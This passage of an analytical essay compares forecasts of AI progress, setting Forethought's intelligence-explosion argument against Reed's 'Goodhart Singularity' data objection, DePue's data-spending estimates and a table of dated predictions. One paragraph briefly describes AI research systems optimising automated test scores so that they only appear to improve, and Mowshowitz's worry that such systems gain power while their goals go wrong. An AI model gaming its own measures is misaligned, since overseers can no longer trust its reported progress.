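Forethought argues that these difficulties would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating, because they would make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. Making each one take 50% longer still leaves every step shorter than the one before:

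| Improvement | No data problem | Every step takes 50% longer | The delay grows by half at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |

In the last column, the delay factor grows from 1.5 to 2.25 and then to about 3.4 instead of staying constant, and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It expects a constant delay because every new technique starts without a literature and every improvement beyond human experts lacks a human source. That is plausible, but each step away from human knowledge could also make mistakes harder to detect.

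After the explosion, models would still have little information about most jobs. Forethought expects them to learn as efficiently as people by then, so they would need far fewer examples. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share their data because their advantage may depend on it. Forethought expects competition to overcome this, and expects AI to learn to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year.

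### The Goodhart Singularity and the data megaproject

Reed doubts that research inside a data centre would lead so quickly to general superintelligence. His title refers to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He argues that:

1. A system becomes good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work.
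3. Learning more efficiently doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply it, because success often depends on how customers, voters or opponents respond.
5. Therefore AI must work in the outside world before it becomes good at most things there.

To show the difference between a description and a record, Reed compares current training with teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because programmers produce text, and a huge amount of it is on the internet. Reed guesses that without the internet, progress in coding would have required people to supply tens of billions of hours of work. At $100 an hour, even ten billion hours would cost $1 trillion. If models need a similar amount of work to learn other professions, buying demonstrations can't be the main way to teach them.

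An isolated AI researcher would also struggle to tell whether its models were improving. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A system that optimised such scores without outside feedback could appear to approach superintelligence when it was only learning to pass its own tests. Mowshowitz also expects automated research to concentrate on what it can measure, but he sees this mainly as a danger, because such systems could become powerful while their goals went wrong.

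Forethought's main answer is that learning methods transfer much better than the models trained with them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero works for both. Researchers could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on unfamiliar accounting software or a complicated video game. Reed thinks a data centre would lack a varied enough set of real problems for this. His objection is strongest for tasks that depend on other people's reactions, and much weaker for tasks done entirely on a computer.

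Forethought and Reed disagree less about the final stage than their papers' titles suggest. Both say that AI will need real-world data to learn real-world jobs. Forethought expects companies to provide enough within about a year, whereas Reed expects that finding customers and persuading them to share their data will be slow and expensive.

DePue thinks developers can automate most knowledge work without an intelligence explosion. In his view, pretraining and reinforcement learning are already nearly sufficient, and the main constraint is data about every application, workflow and unusual case. He estimates that developers spend about $7 billion a year with data vendors and expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which means spending would have to almost double every year. OpenAI reportedly plans to spend $8 billion on data in 2030, less than 8% of the total he expects.

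DePue sees the growth in data spending as part of scaling. Developers have long increased model size and data together, and now that free text is running out, they have to pay for more of the data. He accepts the neutral version of the hypothesis and expects spending on labour to grow enormously. Patel sees much the same purchases as a sign that models can't learn as people do. The two views are compatible, because a method can keep improving with scale and still learn very inefficiently.

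The forecasts also imply different futures for commissioned labour. If DePue is right, experts will do far more of it through 2030, although his total also includes licences for private data. In Forethought's scenario, the work could become intense while AI learns each occupation and then decline quickly. Reed's account implies a shift towards data that businesses produce as a by-product of ordinary work with AI. Total dependence on people could then remain high even if vendors' sales fell.

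### Predictions with dates

Some of these disagreements have dates attached, or at least periods in which one side should start to look wrong:

| Date | Prediction | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Developers release something they call continual learning (learning that goes on after release), but it remains well short of human ability | Patel |
| 2028 | Overall demand for human software engineers is higher than in June 2026 | Patel |
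| 2030 | Models earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but have not automated all knowledge work | Patel |
| 2030 | Developers spend over $100 billion a year on data | DePue |
| About 2031 | AI fully automates AI research and development (median estimate) | Greenblatt |
| About 2033 | AI outperforms people at every job, including by learning on the job (median estimate) | Greenblatt |
| About 2031 to 2036 | Continual learning reaches human level | Patel |
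| About 2035 to 2045 | AGI arrives | Patel |
| About 2055 | AGI arrives, going by the title of their interview | Mechanize's founders |

Patel made most of his predictions in December 2025. After the interview in August 2026, he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that automated research could greatly speed up progress. He had doubted this partly because he thought a lack of expert data would hold it back. He did not publish new dates with that remark, so the later dates in the table may no longer be his best guesses.

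The prediction about software engineers is easy to check but won't settle much about human data. Patel expects demand for engineers to rise largely because AI makes them more productive, which could happen whether models need more expert teaching or less. DePue's $100 billion figure would be more informative with a breakdown. Greenblatt expects AI to do more and more of the work of building environments, so he would presumably be surprised if most of the money went to people writing and labelling individual examples.

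The clearest test is how long it takes to get from fully automated AI research to AI that outperforms people at every job. Greenblatt would expect this to take about a year. The gap between his two median dates is longer because he is unsure when either will happen. Reed would expect it to take much longer than a year, since models would still have to gain experience in each industry in turn. If AI research is fully automated around 2031 and AI still needs separate teaching for insurance, construction and diplomacy several years later, Reed and Patel will have been right about how poorly skills transfer. If one general system learns all three within months, the large purchases of expert data in the 2020s will look more like a temporary expense.
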